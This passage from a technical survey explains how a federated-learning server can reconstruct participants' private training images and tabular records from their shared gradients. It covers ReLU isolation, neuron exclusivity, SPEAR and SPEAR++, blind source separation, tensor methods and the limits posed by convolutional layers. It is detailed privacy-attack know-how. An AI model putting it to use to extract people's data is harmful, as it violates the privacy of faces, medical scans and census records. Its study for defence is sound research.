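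In the configuration that leaked the most, the server recovered about 20 of 30 images, averaged over 200 measurements. It recovered many more images with ReLU than with the other activation functions tested, and dropout raised the number further. The effect of ReLU fits the arithmetic, because a function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, has a positive slope everywhere. Every example therefore normally contributes something to the update, and only a dominant error signal can produce a near-clean copy.

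Enthoven and Al-Ars tested datasets of up to 200 images. In nearly every configuration, the server recovered more than one image per round on average, even from the largest datasets. One image in 200 is a small share, but the server can recover a different image in each round a participant joins. Enthoven and Al-Ars expect wider first layers to reveal more, since each extra neuron is another chance to isolate an image. They caution that their figures apply only to this network.

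### Neuron exclusivity

If the first layer has a bias, a passive server needs only one isolating neuron per example to recover a whole batch, but it also has to identify which reconstructions are clean. Pan, Zhang and colleagues gave a condition under which it can do so, based on exclusively activated neurons, which are ReLU neurons that exactly one example in the batch activates. *Theory-Oriented Deep Leakage from Gradients via Linear Equation Solver* (2020) presents the condition as necessary and sufficient for separating the examples' activation patterns. *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis* (2022) calls it sufficient and leaves the cases in between open.

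The condition requires each example to have at least two exclusively activated neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in every other ReLU layer. The attack works backwards through the network.

1. The attacker starts at the output layer. Suppose the network assigns an example probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three classes, and the third is correct. The error signals are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. If the example alone activates two hidden neurons, with outputs 0.7 and 1.9, then the weight gradients from these neurons are 0.14 and 0.38 at the first output and −0.35 and −0.95 at the third. Dividing third by first gives −2.5 for both neurons. A single neuron would also give −2.5, but the attacker could not tell this number from the result of a mixture. The repeated value shows that both neurons belong to one example. The signs of the ratios give the label, because only the correct class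 has a negative error signal.
2. The attacker then looks at the incoming weights of an exclusive neuron. Their gradients are the neuron's error signal times the previous layer's outputs for that one example, so the nonzero entries show which neurons the example activated there. At least one of these must again be exclusive for the attacker to continue down to the first layer.
3. Once the attacker knows which neurons each example activated, every ReLU in the network either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. The equations that connect the gradients to the inputs become linear, and a standard solver finds the inputs.

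Pan and colleagues tested the attack on batches of eight images that met the condition, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. The table compares the attack's mean squared error per pixel with that of Geiping and colleagues' method, which searches for images that produce a matching gradient. Pixel values range from −1 to 1.

| Images | Pan and colleagues | Search method |
|---|---|---|
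| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.296 |
| Faces (Facescrub) | 0.002 | 0.360 |
| Skin lesions (DermaMNIST) | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Organ scans (OrganMNIST) | 0.012 | 0.263 |
| Retinas (RetinaMNIST) | 0.030 | 0.993 |

An error of 0.001 means that a pixel is typically off by about 0.03, and an error of 0.296 means about 0.54. The attack identified every label correctly, while the search method found between 51% and 78% of them. The attack also worked on batches of up to 128 faces with little loss of quality. For that test, the researchers had slightly altered the images so that each batch met the condition, so the result shows how accurate the attack is on suitable batches but not how often large batches are suitable.

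Pan and colleagues measured this frequency for batches of eight, with 1,000 random batches per setting. The share of batches that met the condition rose steeply with hidden-layer width, and on the retina images it was above 60% at 1,000 neurons. The share usually peaked at four or five layers and then dropped sharply in deeper networks, presumably because each added layer must also contain an exclusive neuron for each example. Training raised the share on some datasets and lowered it on others.

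Some batches provably cannot be recovered from the gradient alone. If all the examples activate the same first-layer neurons, and the batch has more examples than the layer has neurons, then infinitely many different batches produce the same gradient. In one experiment with eight images and a first layer of seven neurons, altering nearly every image beyond recognition changed the gradient by only about 10⁻⁸. Such batches rarely occur naturally in ReLU networks, because examples seldom activate exactly the same neurons.

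The subtraction method works for some of the many batches that meet neither condition. It can start from a single isolated example and does not require every example to have exclusive neurons in every layer.

### Several passes over many examples

Under federated averaging, the mixture formula still holds for a first-layer neuron, but the mixture includes every example from all the participant's local steps. If all batches have the same size, the coefficient of example i is Sᵢ ÷ (S₁ + S₂ + …), where Sᵢ is the sum of that example's error signals over all the steps that used it. Suppose the participant trains on x₁ in one step, with error signal 1.2, and on x₂ in the next, with −0.4. The division gives (−0.2, 0.6, 1.3), the same result as if x₁ and x₂ had shared a batch. Fowl and colleagues conclude that spreading examples over several steps is not fundamentally safer than putting them in one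 large batch.

Training for several passes before sharing the update makes accidental isolation less likely. A neuron returns a clean example only if all the participant's other examples leave it inactive at every step. The weights change between steps, so an example that fell just below the threshold in the first pass can cross it in the second. Dropout also becomes less useful to the attacker. If a second example would normally activate the neuron, 50% dropout has a 1 in 2 chance of preventing this in one pass, but only a 1 in 32 chance of preventing it in all of five passes.

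The best available measurements suggest that isolation nevertheless survives several passes. Boenisch and colleagues gave each participant five batches of 10 CIFAR-10 images and recovered 58% of them after one pass and 62% after five. With five batches of 40, they recovered 21% and 28%. However, in these tests the server had altered the first-layer weights so that few examples activated each neuron, which an honest-but-curious server would not do. For ordinary weights, they measured only single gradients at different stages of training. The share of images they recovered from a batch of 100 rose from 5% at the start to 17% after 30 epochs for MNIST, and from 23% to 27% for CIFAR-10. Training therefore does not seem to destroy isolation, but these measurements do not show how much survives in the sum of many steps.

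Local steps are a greater obstacle to subtraction, because the server needs the intermediate weights to compute a recovered example's error signals at each step, and it doesn't have them. Gong and colleagues handle a similar problem by assuming that every local epoch changes the weights by the same amount. They estimate the gradient by dividing the total change by −η times the number of epochs, then fill in the intermediate weights. On photographs of skin lesions with a local batch size of 8, their attack gave clearer images than the earlier attack by Fowl and colleagues, though both require a malicious server. The estimate should be best when the learning rate is small and the weights barely move, and it should get worse as the participant trains for longer.

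## Separating mixed examples with linear algebra

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a mixture of the examples in the batch. Each neuron in a layer gives a different mixture of the same examples, so a server can often recover the whole batch by comparing the mixtures, even if no neuron isolates an example.

### The gradient as a product of two matrices

Take a fully connected layer with n inputs and m neurons, and arrange its weight gradient as a matrix G with one row per neuron and one column per input value. By the mixture formula, each row is a sum of the examples, weighted by that neuron's error signals. In matrix form,

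G = D × Xᵀ.

D holds the error signals, with one row per neuron and one column per example. X holds the inputs, with one column per example, and the transpose Xᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so that each example is a row. (The factor 1/B from averaging can go into D.)

In the earlier example, x₁ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and x₂ = (1.0, 0.3, 0.1). One neuron has error signals 1.2 and −0.4, and a second has 0.5 and 0.5. The neurons' weight gradients are (−0.16, 0.48, 1.04) and (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), and their bias gradients are 0.8 and 1.0. With 1,000 neurons, G would have 1,000 rows, but each would still be a sum of multiples of x₁ and x₂.

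The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of lists from which one can build all its rows in this way, so the rank of G is at most the batch size B. It equals B if no example is a sum of multiples of the other examples and the same holds for the columns of D, which requires B to be at most n and at most m. In that case, the server can find the batch size by computing the rank. Two copies of the same image add at most one to the rank.

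The rank does not determine the examples. The false input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), which is the average of x₁ and x₂, also fits the gradients above when paired with x₂. The error signals for these two inputs are then 2.4 and −1.6 at the first neuron and 1 and 0 at the second. The bias gradients also match.

G can be factorized in infinitely many ways, because if G = LR, then G = (LQ)(Q⁻¹R) for every invertible B×B matrix Q. Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024) prove in *SPEAR* that exactly one Q gives the true error signals and inputs, provided both have full rank. To recover 20 images, the server therefore has to find the 400 entries of Q, whatever the resolution of the images. To identify the right Q, it needs some further fact about the inputs or the error signals.

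### The Cocktail Party Attack

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses facts about images to separate the mixed examples. It treats the task as blind source separation, a problem from signal processing. For example, four people talk at once at a party, four microphones each record a different blend, and a listener wants to recover each voice without knowing how the voices were blended. In the attack, the images correspond to the voices and the neurons to the microphones.

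The attack adjusts a B×B unmixing matrix until the images it produces look like separate photographs. It favours pixel values that do not follow a bell curve, because a sum of many independent signals tends towards a bell curve and a single photograph usually doesn't. It also favours images whose neighbouring pixels differ little, and penalises similar rows in the unmixing matrix. In a test on Tiny-ImageNet (64×64 colour photographs), the penalty on similar rows mattered most. Without it, the attack recovered the same image several times. Removing the bell-curve term made little difference.

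Kariyappa and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons for 20 epochs, then attacked gradients from images the network had not seen. The table compares their attack with Geiping and colleagues' search method, using the average LPIPS over five batches. LPIPS measures visual difference, and a score of 0 means the images are identical.

| Batch size | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
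|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cocktail Party | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.352 | 0.521 | 0.610 |
| CIFAR-10, search | 0.283 | 0.491 | 0.569 | 0.610 | 0.614 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Cocktail Party | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.217 | 0.232 | 0.388 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, search | 0.182 | 0.368 | 0.620 | 0.687 | 0.720 |

For 64 images from Tiny-ImageNet, the search adjusts 786,432 pixel values, while the unmixing matrix has 4,096 entries. The larger images also separate better than the small ones, probably because each extra pixel provides another sample for telling the sources apart.

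The recovered images are approximate, and some may come out as negatives. The method fails if the batch has more examples than the layer has neurons, and on CIFAR-10 it had lost nearly all its advantage by the time the two numbers were equal. The batch size of 1,024 in the paper's abstract refers to feature vectors inside a convolutional network. The attack does not require ReLU, but it does require data with the right statistics, such as smoothness, which a table of medical records lacks.

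### SPEAR: finding the mixing matrix from the zeros

*SPEAR* assumes nothing about the data and instead uses the zeros that ReLU puts in the error signals. In an untrained network, a neuron is inactive for about half the examples, so about half the entries of D are zero. A wrong choice of Q mixes the columns of D and fills in most of these zeros.

The attack starts with a standard factorization of G into L × R, which also reveals B. For each column q of the unknown matrix Q, L × q lists one example's error signal at every neuron. This signal is zero at any neuron the example does not activate, so each such neuron gives one linear equation on q. Since q has B entries and its scale does not matter yet, B − 1 of these equations are enough to determine it.

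The server doesn't know which neurons are inactive for which example, so it guesses:

1. It draws B − 1 rows of L at random and solves for the q that gives zero on all of them.
2. It computes L × q for the whole layer and counts the zeros. With 400 neurons and 20 examples, a correct q gives about 200 zeros. A wrong one usually gives the 19 that the equations force and few others. The server discards any q with fewer than 39.5% zeros, a threshold that rejects a correct one less than once in 100,000 times.
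3. It removes duplicates and picks the B candidates with the most zeros, as long as none is redundant.
4. It computes the inputs that these candidates imply and passes them through the layer's known weights. Every zero error signal should belong to a neuron that the input leaves inactive, and every nonzero one to an active neuron. The server swaps candidates to improve the agreement and stops when it is perfect.

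The bias gradients set the scale of each q, because each neuron's bias gradient is the sum of its error signals.

This condition is much easier to satisfy than isolation. If each neuron were active for each image independently with probability 1/2, the chance that at least one of 200 neurons isolates a given image in a batch of 20 would be about 1 in 5,000. But about 100 of the neurons would be inactive for that image, and almost any 19 of them would determine its q.

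Most of the computation goes into guessing sets of neurons. A random draw of B − 1 neurons is useful only if all of them are inactive for the same example, which happens with probability of about B ÷ 2ᴮ⁻¹. For 16 examples this is 1 in 2,048, and the server needs about 180,000 draws to find all 16 columns. Each additional example roughly doubles the number of draws.

Dimitrov and colleagues ran most of their tests on untrained networks with six layers of 200 neurons, using batches of 20. They recovered 99 of 100 batches exactly, apart from rounding, on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, and ImageNet at 256×256 and 720×720 pixels. Each batch took one to three minutes. On the smaller ImageNet images, the reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for Geiping and colleagues' search, which was also given the correct labels. At 20 decibels, a pixel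 is typically off by a tenth of the brightness range, and at 120 by a millionth.

The attack also works on tabular data. It recovered every categorical entry from batches of 16 census records, and its average error on the numerical fields was 20, compared with 4,923 for an earlier attack designed for tables. On image data, it performed equally well when all images in a batch shared one label, a case that is hard for search methods.

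With batches of 24 images, the success rate on the 200-neuron network fell to 63%, because many batches needed more than the two billion draws the researchers allowed. With 2,000 neurons, they still recovered every batch. In practice, speed therefore limits the method to about 25 images per batch. The researchers raised this limit by first running a search and using the blurry images it produced to guess which neurons are inactive for each example. This recovered all ten batches of 50 images with 400 neurons, and six of ten batches of 100 with 2,000 neurons.

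A harder limit is that B cannot exceed n or m. Photographs have far more pixels than any batch has images, so only the number of neurons matters. But the method cannot recover a batch of eleven records from a table with ten input columns, however wide the layer. The filter can also reject an example that activates unusually many neurons. This happened for a while during training on MNIST and slightly lowered the success rate, although trained networks otherwise needed fewer draws than untrained ones.

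Several local steps do much less harm here than they do to the subtraction method. If a participant takes T plain steps on the same data, the update of the first layer is

−η × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_T) × Xᵀ,

which has the same form as a single gradient. An example that is missing from a mini-batch simply contributes a column of zeros at that step. The zeros in the sum survive wherever a neuron stays inactive for an example throughout, and in practice most did. With 20 images from Tiny-ImageNet, the attack recovered 90% of batches after 50 steps on the full set, and 97% after 20 passes in mini-batches of five. Local Adam, however, would destroy the product form.

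### What SPEAR++ changed

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random draws with a guided search. It starts from a random q of length 1 and adjusts it step by step to reduce the sum of the absolute values in L × q. This sum tends to be smallest where many entries are exactly zero, so many starting points lead towards a true column. The search algorithms come from dictionary learning, the study of how to factorize a matrix into a sparse part and an unknown part. The filtering and scaling are the same as in *SPEAR*.

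The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a network with three hidden layers, using a million starting points per batch. A batch counts as recovered if its average PSNR is above 90 decibels.

| Neurons per layer | Batches recovered, by batch size |
|---|---|
| 200 | 20 images: 95%; 25 images: 77%; 30 images: 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 images: 100%; 100 images: 41%; 150 images: 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 images: 100%; 150 images: 100%; 210 images: 7% |

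A different optimizer raised the last figure to 77%. The running time no longer doubles with each example, but for every layer width the method fails above a certain batch size, which is well below the number of neurons. This limit grows slightly more slowly than the width. The gain over random draws is therefore small on a network of 200 neurons, and large batches require a first layer with thousands. *SPEAR++* also recovered 92% of batches of 150 images, at a lower standard of quality (25 decibels), when a participant trained a network with 4,000 neurons per layer for 15 passes in mini-batches of 30.

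### Recovery by tensor decomposition

Neither version of the attack works if the error signals contain no exact zeros. Leaky ReLU produces none because it multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of zeroing them, and the sigmoid produces none either. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) shows that the gradient can still determine the batch.

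Their basic case is a network with one hidden layer, in which every output weight is 1/m and the first-layer weights are random draws from a normal distribution. With a squared loss, the gradient of neuron j's output weight is, up to a constant factor,

gⱼ = r₁σ(wⱼ·x₁) + … + r_Bσ(wⱼ·x_B),

where σ is the activation function, wⱼ·xᵢ is the neuron's weighted sum for example i, and rᵢ is the network's prediction error on that example. In a wide network, rᵢ hardly depends on any single neuron. The m gradients are therefore m readings of one function of w, taken at random points that the server knows.

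The server can then use Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, to estimate the average derivatives of that function without differentiating it. In one dimension, if w is a standard normal variable, the average of g(w) × (w³ − 3w) equals the average third derivative of g. In n dimensions, the third derivative is a three-way table, or tensor, to which each example contributes a multiple of all products xₐ × x_b × x_c of its values. The third dimension removes the ambiguity because a three-way table of this kind has only one factorization if the examples are linearly independent, whereas a two-way table has infinitely many.

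The theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent and have length 1, that the labels are 1 or −1, and that the activation function σ is sufficiently curved. If σ is linear, the gradient contains only one weighted sum of all the inputs, and no method can separate them. If σ is quadratic, the gradient reveals only the subspace the inputs span. ReLU satisfies the condition if the server uses a four-way table.

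Under these assumptions, the batch size can grow with the fourth root of n, and the error shrinks in proportion to √(n/m). For a 32×32 colour image, n is 3,072 and its fourth root is about 7. If we ignore the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 10% would require about 300,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs m to be much larger than n, even though counting equations suggests that m need only exceed B. Their main experiment used 5,000 neurons and two synthetic inputs, and the errors were small for tanh and sigmoid.

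As an attack, this is far weaker than *SPEAR*, which needs only 200 neurons for photographs with over a million values. The theorem is more useful for interpreting failed attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient already contains enough information to reconstruct the batch, so a search that fails to do so has probably gotten stuck.

### Confining a search to the right subspace

Bouros and Liavas (November 2026) combine the linear structure with a search, so their method can be used with any activation function. They start from a lemma about the mixtures that the division method returns. The coefficients of each mixture sum to 1, so the mixture lies in the affine hull of the layer's inputs, the smallest flat surface that contains them all. For two inputs, the hull is a straight line. In the example above, the division gives (−0.2, 0.6, 1.3) for the first neuron and (0.6, 0.4, 0.5)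 for the second. The line through these points passes through x₁ halfway between them, and reaches x₂ if extended past the second point by half the distance between them.

So the server knows the line through x₁ and x₂ but not where on it they lie. The weight gradients alone would give only the plane through x₁, x₂ and the origin, so the bias gradients remove one dimension. With B examples, the server needs usable mixtures from at least B neurons to estimate the affine hull of the inputs. The researchers give neurons with larger bias gradients more weight in this estimate.

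They add this knowledge to Geiping and colleagues' search in two ways. The "hard" version allows only candidate images that lie in the hull, and the "soft" version penalises each image by its squared distance from the hull. Both versions also penalise inputs to deeper fully connected layers that fall outside those layers' own hulls. For comparison, each version also has a linear form that ignores the biases.

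The tests used networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained for 20 epochs. The table gives the average LPIPS over five batches when the attacker knows the batch size.

| Images and activation | Batch size | Search alone | Cocktail Party | Search with soft affine penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 64 | 0.482 | 0.286 | 0.206 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 256 | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.587 |
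| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | 64 | 0.703 | 0.230 | 0.563 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ReLU | 256 | 0.739 | 0.387 | 0.685 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | 64 | 0.329 | 0.229 | 0.067 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, leaky ReLU | 256 | 0.556 | 0.394 | 0.331 |

The attack did poorly on Tiny-ImageNet with ReLU because at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to estimate a hull for batches of 16 or more. Leaky ReLU keeps every neuron active, which removes the zeros that *SPEAR* needs but gives this attack more neurons for estimating the hull. With leaky ReLU on Tiny-ImageNet, the linear penalty did better than the affine one for batches of 16 and 32, and the affine penalty did better for larger batches.

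At small batch sizes, the search sometimes found the same image twice and missed another. Overestimating the batch size mostly fixed this. For 16 CIFAR-10 images and ReLU, searching for 32 images reduced the soft affine version's error from 0.161 to 0.034. The plain search also improved, from 0.206 to 0.155. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which keeps only the best 16 reconstructions. For 128 images, assuming 160 made the soft affine result slightly worse. Underestimating the batch size did more harm, with the error rising to 0.236 when the attacker searched for 12 images instead of 16.

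An attacker with a noise-free gradient can usually get the batch size from the gradient's rank, so a wrong guess matters mainly when noise hides the rank. Bouros and Liavas did not run *SPEAR* or *SPEAR++* on the same networks. Those two methods recover the images exactly when a ReLU layer is wide enough for its batch. The subspace penalties are more useful for layers that lack the zeros ReLU produces.

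## Why the division fails on a convolutional layer

The attacks described so far depend on neurons that receive the whole input and use each weight once. A convolutional filter reuses its weights on every patch of the image, so its gradient is the sum of contributions from every patch. A server can still divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, but the result is a single patch-sized blend of all the patches.

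### The gradient of a filter weight

Consider a filter of width 2 that slides along a list of four input values. It has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and it fits at three positions:

z₁ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

z₂ = w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + b

z₃ = w₁x₃ + w₂x₄ + b

Each position has its own weighted sum and therefore its own error signal. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises z₁ by x₁ times that amount, z₂ by x₂ times and z₃ by x₃ times. Each change affects the loss at the rate of its own error signal, and the chain rule adds the effects:

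gradient of w₁ = δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃x₃

gradient of w₂ = δ₁x₂ + δ₂x₃ + δ₃x₄

gradient of b = δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃

The bias gradient is no longer a single error signal but the sum of three, and the server does not see the separate terms.

The same rule covers images. Grosse and Martens (2016), in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers*, state it for any number of channels and filters. The gradient of a filter weight is the sum, over all positions, of the error signal δ at that position times the input value the weight multiplies there. Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *R-CONV*, work through a 3×3 grid and a 2×2 filter, which fits at four positions. With the grid numbered 1 to 9 row by row, the gradient of the filter's top left weight is δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + δ₃x₄ + δ₄x₅. Each of the four weights multiplies the centre value x₅ at one position, so x₅ appears in all four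 weight gradients, while the corner value x₁ appears in only one.

Now put numbers into the one-dimensional case. Let x = (1, 2, 0, 3) and let the error signals be 1, −1 and 2. Then

gradient of w₁ = 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = −1

gradient of w₂ = 1 × 2 − 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 8

gradient of b = 1 − 1 + 2 = 2

and the division returns (−0.5, 4). The patches in x are (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 3), so the result matches none of them. Neither number even occurs in the input.

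### One image acts as a batch of patches

The result (−0.5, 4) is half of the first patch, minus half of the second, plus the whole of the third. In general, for a filter that fits at P positions,

gradient of the weights = δ₁ × patch₁ + … + δ_P × patch_P

gradient of the bias = δ₁ + … + δ_P

This is the mixture formula for a batch, with patches in place of examples. Much training software computes it this way. Grosse and Martens describe an operation that copies the patch around every position into a row of a large matrix, so that the convolution becomes an ordinary matrix multiplication. A batch of M images produces M × P rows, and the multiplication treats patches from the same image the same way as patches from different images. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) uses the same equivalence, with the positions as an extra dimension of the data.

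A 3×3 filter fits at 900 positions on a 32×32 colour image, and at each position it reads a patch of 27 values. Training on one photograph therefore gives the filter a batch of 900 examples, and training on eight gives it a batch of 7,200.

The division returns one 3×3 colour tile per filter. Because the coefficients add up to 1, the tile exactly preserves whatever all patches have in common, so an image of one flat colour gives a tile of that colour. For an ordinary photograph, the tile is a blend in which some patches have negative coefficients. Its 27 numbers are fewer than 1% of the 3,072 values in the image, and the other 31 filters return other blends of the same patches.

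ReLU can isolate a single patch, just as it can isolate a single example. If a filter's weighted sum is positive at only one of the 900 positions, the error signals at the other positions are zero and the division returns that patch exactly. The server would then have nine correct pixels but would not know where in the image they belong. This should happen less often than the isolation of whole images in a fully connected layer, because neighbouring patches overlap and look alike, so a filter that is active for one is usually active for several.

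Low-rank separation, as in *SPEAR*, does not help separate the patches, because it requires a batch no larger than the number of inputs to a neuron. Here the batch is the 900 patches, and a filter has only 27 inputs. *Scalable and Practical Natural Gradient for Large-Scale Deep Learning* (2020) writes a convolution as a weight matrix times a patch matrix, which here are 32×27 and 27×900. The gradient has the shape of the weight matrix, so its rank is at most 27, and adding more filters would not raise that limit. The 900 patches of a typical photograph also span all 27 dimensions of patch space, so knowing the subspace they span rules out no candidate patches. Bouros and Liavas therefore apply their subspace penalties only to fully connected layers.

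The sum over positions also discards the order of its terms, so the gradient stays the same if the patches and their error signals move together to new positions. Geiping and colleagues used their search method to test a consequence of this. They compared an ordinary convolutional network, which pads the image with zeros at the edges, with one that uses circular padding, in which a filter that leaves the image on the right comes back in on the left. With circular padding, a shifted image has the same gradient as the original. They recovered a fairly good picture from the ordinary network, but from the other they recovered the object in separated pieces and lost its location. They conclude that zero-padding is itself a privacy risk, since an attacker can use the edges to work out where things are.

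### Different inputs with the same gradient

A cleverer calculation than the division cannot rescue the one-dimensional example. Take x′ = (0, 3, 1, 3), whose patches are (0, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 3). With the same error signals, the gradients are

gradient of w₁ = 0 − 3 + 2 = −1

gradient of w₂ = 3 − 1 + 6 = 8

and the bias gradient is again 2. The input (7, 8, 0, 0) also gives these values. In fact we can choose x₃ and x₄ freely and then find x₁ and x₂ to match, because the two weight gradients supply two equations for four unknown values. A second filter would supply two more.

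Different inputs often lead to different error signals, but they can also lead to the same ones. For example, let the filter have weights (1, 1) and bias 0, followed by ReLU and one output neuron with weights (1, −1, 2) and no activation function. The filter's outputs are (3, 2, 3) for x and (3, 4, 4) for x′, and the network's output is 7 for both. With a squared loss and a target of 6.5, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1, so the filter's error signals are 1, −1 and 2 for both inputs. The two inputs then produce identical gradients for every parameter of the convolutional layer. Only the gradients of the output neuron's weights differ, and they are (3, 2, 3) for x and (3, 4, 4) for x′.

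### Counting weights against input values

Once the server knows a layer's error signals, the gradient of each weight gives one linear equation on the layer's input, which Zhu and Blaschko call a gradient constraint. A layer therefore has as many gradient constraints as weights. Even a single fully connected neuron supplies enough equations to solve for the input, but a convolutional layer may not.

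The table compares a fully connected layer with five convolutional ones. ResNet and VGG-16 are image classifiers that usually take photographs of 224×224 pixels, and AlexNet is an older classifier whose second layer Grosse and Martens use as their running example. (They print its number of weights as 245,760, but 128 × 48 × 5 × 5 is 153,600.)

| Layer | Input values | Weights | Weights per neuron or filter | Positions |
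|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 128 neurons, 32×32 colour image | 3,072 | 393,216 | 3,072 | 1 |
| 32 filters of 3×3, same image | 3,072 | 864 | 27 | 900 |
| ResNet, first layer (64 filters of 7×7) | 150,528 | 9,408 | 147 | 12,544 |
| VGG-16, first layer (64 filters of 3×3) | 150,528 | 1,728 | 27 | 50,176 |
| AlexNet, second layer (128 filters of 5×5) | 34,992 | 153,600 | 1,200 | 729 |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer (512 filters of 3×3) | 100,352 | 2,359,296 | 4,608 | 196 |

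In the small network's first layer, the server has 864 equations for 3,072 unknown values. ResNet's first layer has 9,408 equations for 150,528 values, or one equation for every 16 unknowns. With so few equations, infinitely many inputs fit the layer's gradient even if the server knows every error signal.

The number of input channels does not affect this comparison. A weight for the red channel multiplies only red values, so the equations split into a separate set for each channel, and every set has the same coefficients. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) derives from this that the number of filters must be at least the width times the height of the feature map, divided by the number of entries in the filter's grid. For 3×3 filters on a 32×32 image, this is 1,024 ÷ 9, or 114 filters when rounded up,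 but the small network has only 32. ResNet's first layer would need 1,024 filters and has 64. VGG-16's last convolutional layer would need only 22 because its feature map is 14×14, and it has 512.

The count of equations is a best case for the attacker, because some of them may be redundant. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds, in a theoretical analysis of two-layer networks, that the gradient of a one-dimensional convolutional filter lies close to a subspace of at most two dimensions. The rest of the gradient is small, so any extra detail it carries would be the first to be lost to rounding or added noise.

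### What the original explanations got right

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, treated fully connected and convolutional layers alike. They noted that a convolutional layer's gradient is a convolution of the error signals with the layer's features (its feature-map values), and concluded that an observer could use updates to infer feature values. Their experiments support a weaker claim and did not recover any photograph. They trained a classifier on gradients from their own labelled photographs to recognise whether a batch of 32 photographs showed people with a certain property. For sunglasses it scored a perfect 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing, although the network was learning to classify gender. The gradients came from the whole network, including two fully connected layers, so the result does not show how much the convolutional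 layers contributed.

A year later, Zhu and colleagues wrote that an observer can infer feature values from the updates of a fully connected layer but not from those of a convolutional one, because "the size of the features is far larger than the size of weights". That size comparison holds for layers near the image but not for deep ones. The small network's first layer has 3.6 input values per weight, and VGG-16's has 87. In a typical network, pooling or larger steps then shrink the feature map while the number of filters grows. The first seven of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers have fewer weights than input values, but the other six have more, and the last has more than 23 weights per input value.

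The division also fails in deep layers that have more weights than input values, so a shortage of weights cannot explain the failure. It uses one filter at a time, and in VGG-16's last convolutional layer each filter's gradient still blends 196 patches. A shortage of weights causes a separate problem in early layers, where no method can find a unique input from the layer's gradient equations alone.

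Zhu and Blaschko attributed the failure to a "dimension mismatch", because the division returns only as many numbers as the filter has weights, and the layer's input has more. This holds for every convolutional layer, early or late, whose filters are smaller than its input, so it describes the division's failure better than the count does. But the phrase could suggest that the server gets part of the input, when it actually gets a sum that may not match any part of it.

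The same paper gives the underlying reason in its criticism of a parallel study by Fan and colleagues, who had treated convolutional and fully connected networks as equivalent. One can indeed write a convolution as a fully connected layer with many zeros and repeated weights. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* does this for one-dimensional filters. In the example, the equivalent weight matrix is

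| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | w₁ | w₂ | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | w₁ | w₂ | 0 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0 | w₁ | w₂ |

If its twelve entries were independent weights, their gradients for x = (1, 2, 0, 3) would be

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| z₂ | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| z₃ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Each row is a multiple of x, and dividing any row by its error signal would recover the whole input. But the participant sends only the sum of the entries that belong to each weight, which is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 for w₁ and 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 for w₂. Training adds these entries because the weight is shared, and the addition destroys the separate multiples of x. Chen and Campbell (2021), in *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification*, also name weight sharing as the reason a convolutional layer's input is in general not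 unique.

Eltaras and colleagues objected in 2024 that Zhu and Blaschko had underestimated the number of gradient constraints in convolutional layers. The objection is fair for deep layers, which have many such constraints that earlier attacks had made little use of. It is less fair to the paper itself, because Zhu and Blaschko were describing a shortage in the layers closest to the data. They also said that a convolutional layer has far fewer gradient constraints than its fully connected equivalent, which is true at any depth.

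The general formula in *R-CONV* undercounts the gradient constraints. It multiplies the number of entries in the filter's grid by the number of filters but leaves out the number of input channels, then compares the result with the number of input values across all channels. For AlexNet's second layer, this gives 3,200 constraints against 34,992 values, so the layer appears to protect its input. The correct number of constraints is 153,600. Applying the formula to one channel at a time corrects the comparison, giving 3,200 constraints against 729 values.

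Even if one layer's gradient has too little information to recover the image, the whole update may have enough. Geiping and colleagues compare the number of parameters in the entire network with the number of pixels. If there are fewer parameters than pixels, reconstruction is at least as hard as restoring an image from incomplete data. Most vision networks have far more parameters than pixels, but this does not guarantee recovery, because the equations that connect the image to the later layers' gradients are nonlinear and can be very sensitive to small errors.

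### Filters with a single position

If the filter is as large as the input and there is no padding, the sum over positions has only one term, and the filter formula becomes the fully connected one. For example, a filter of width 4 fits at only one position on x = (1, 2, 0, 3). With an error signal of 2, its weight gradients are (2, 4, 0, 6) and its bias gradient is 2, so dividing the first by the second returns x.

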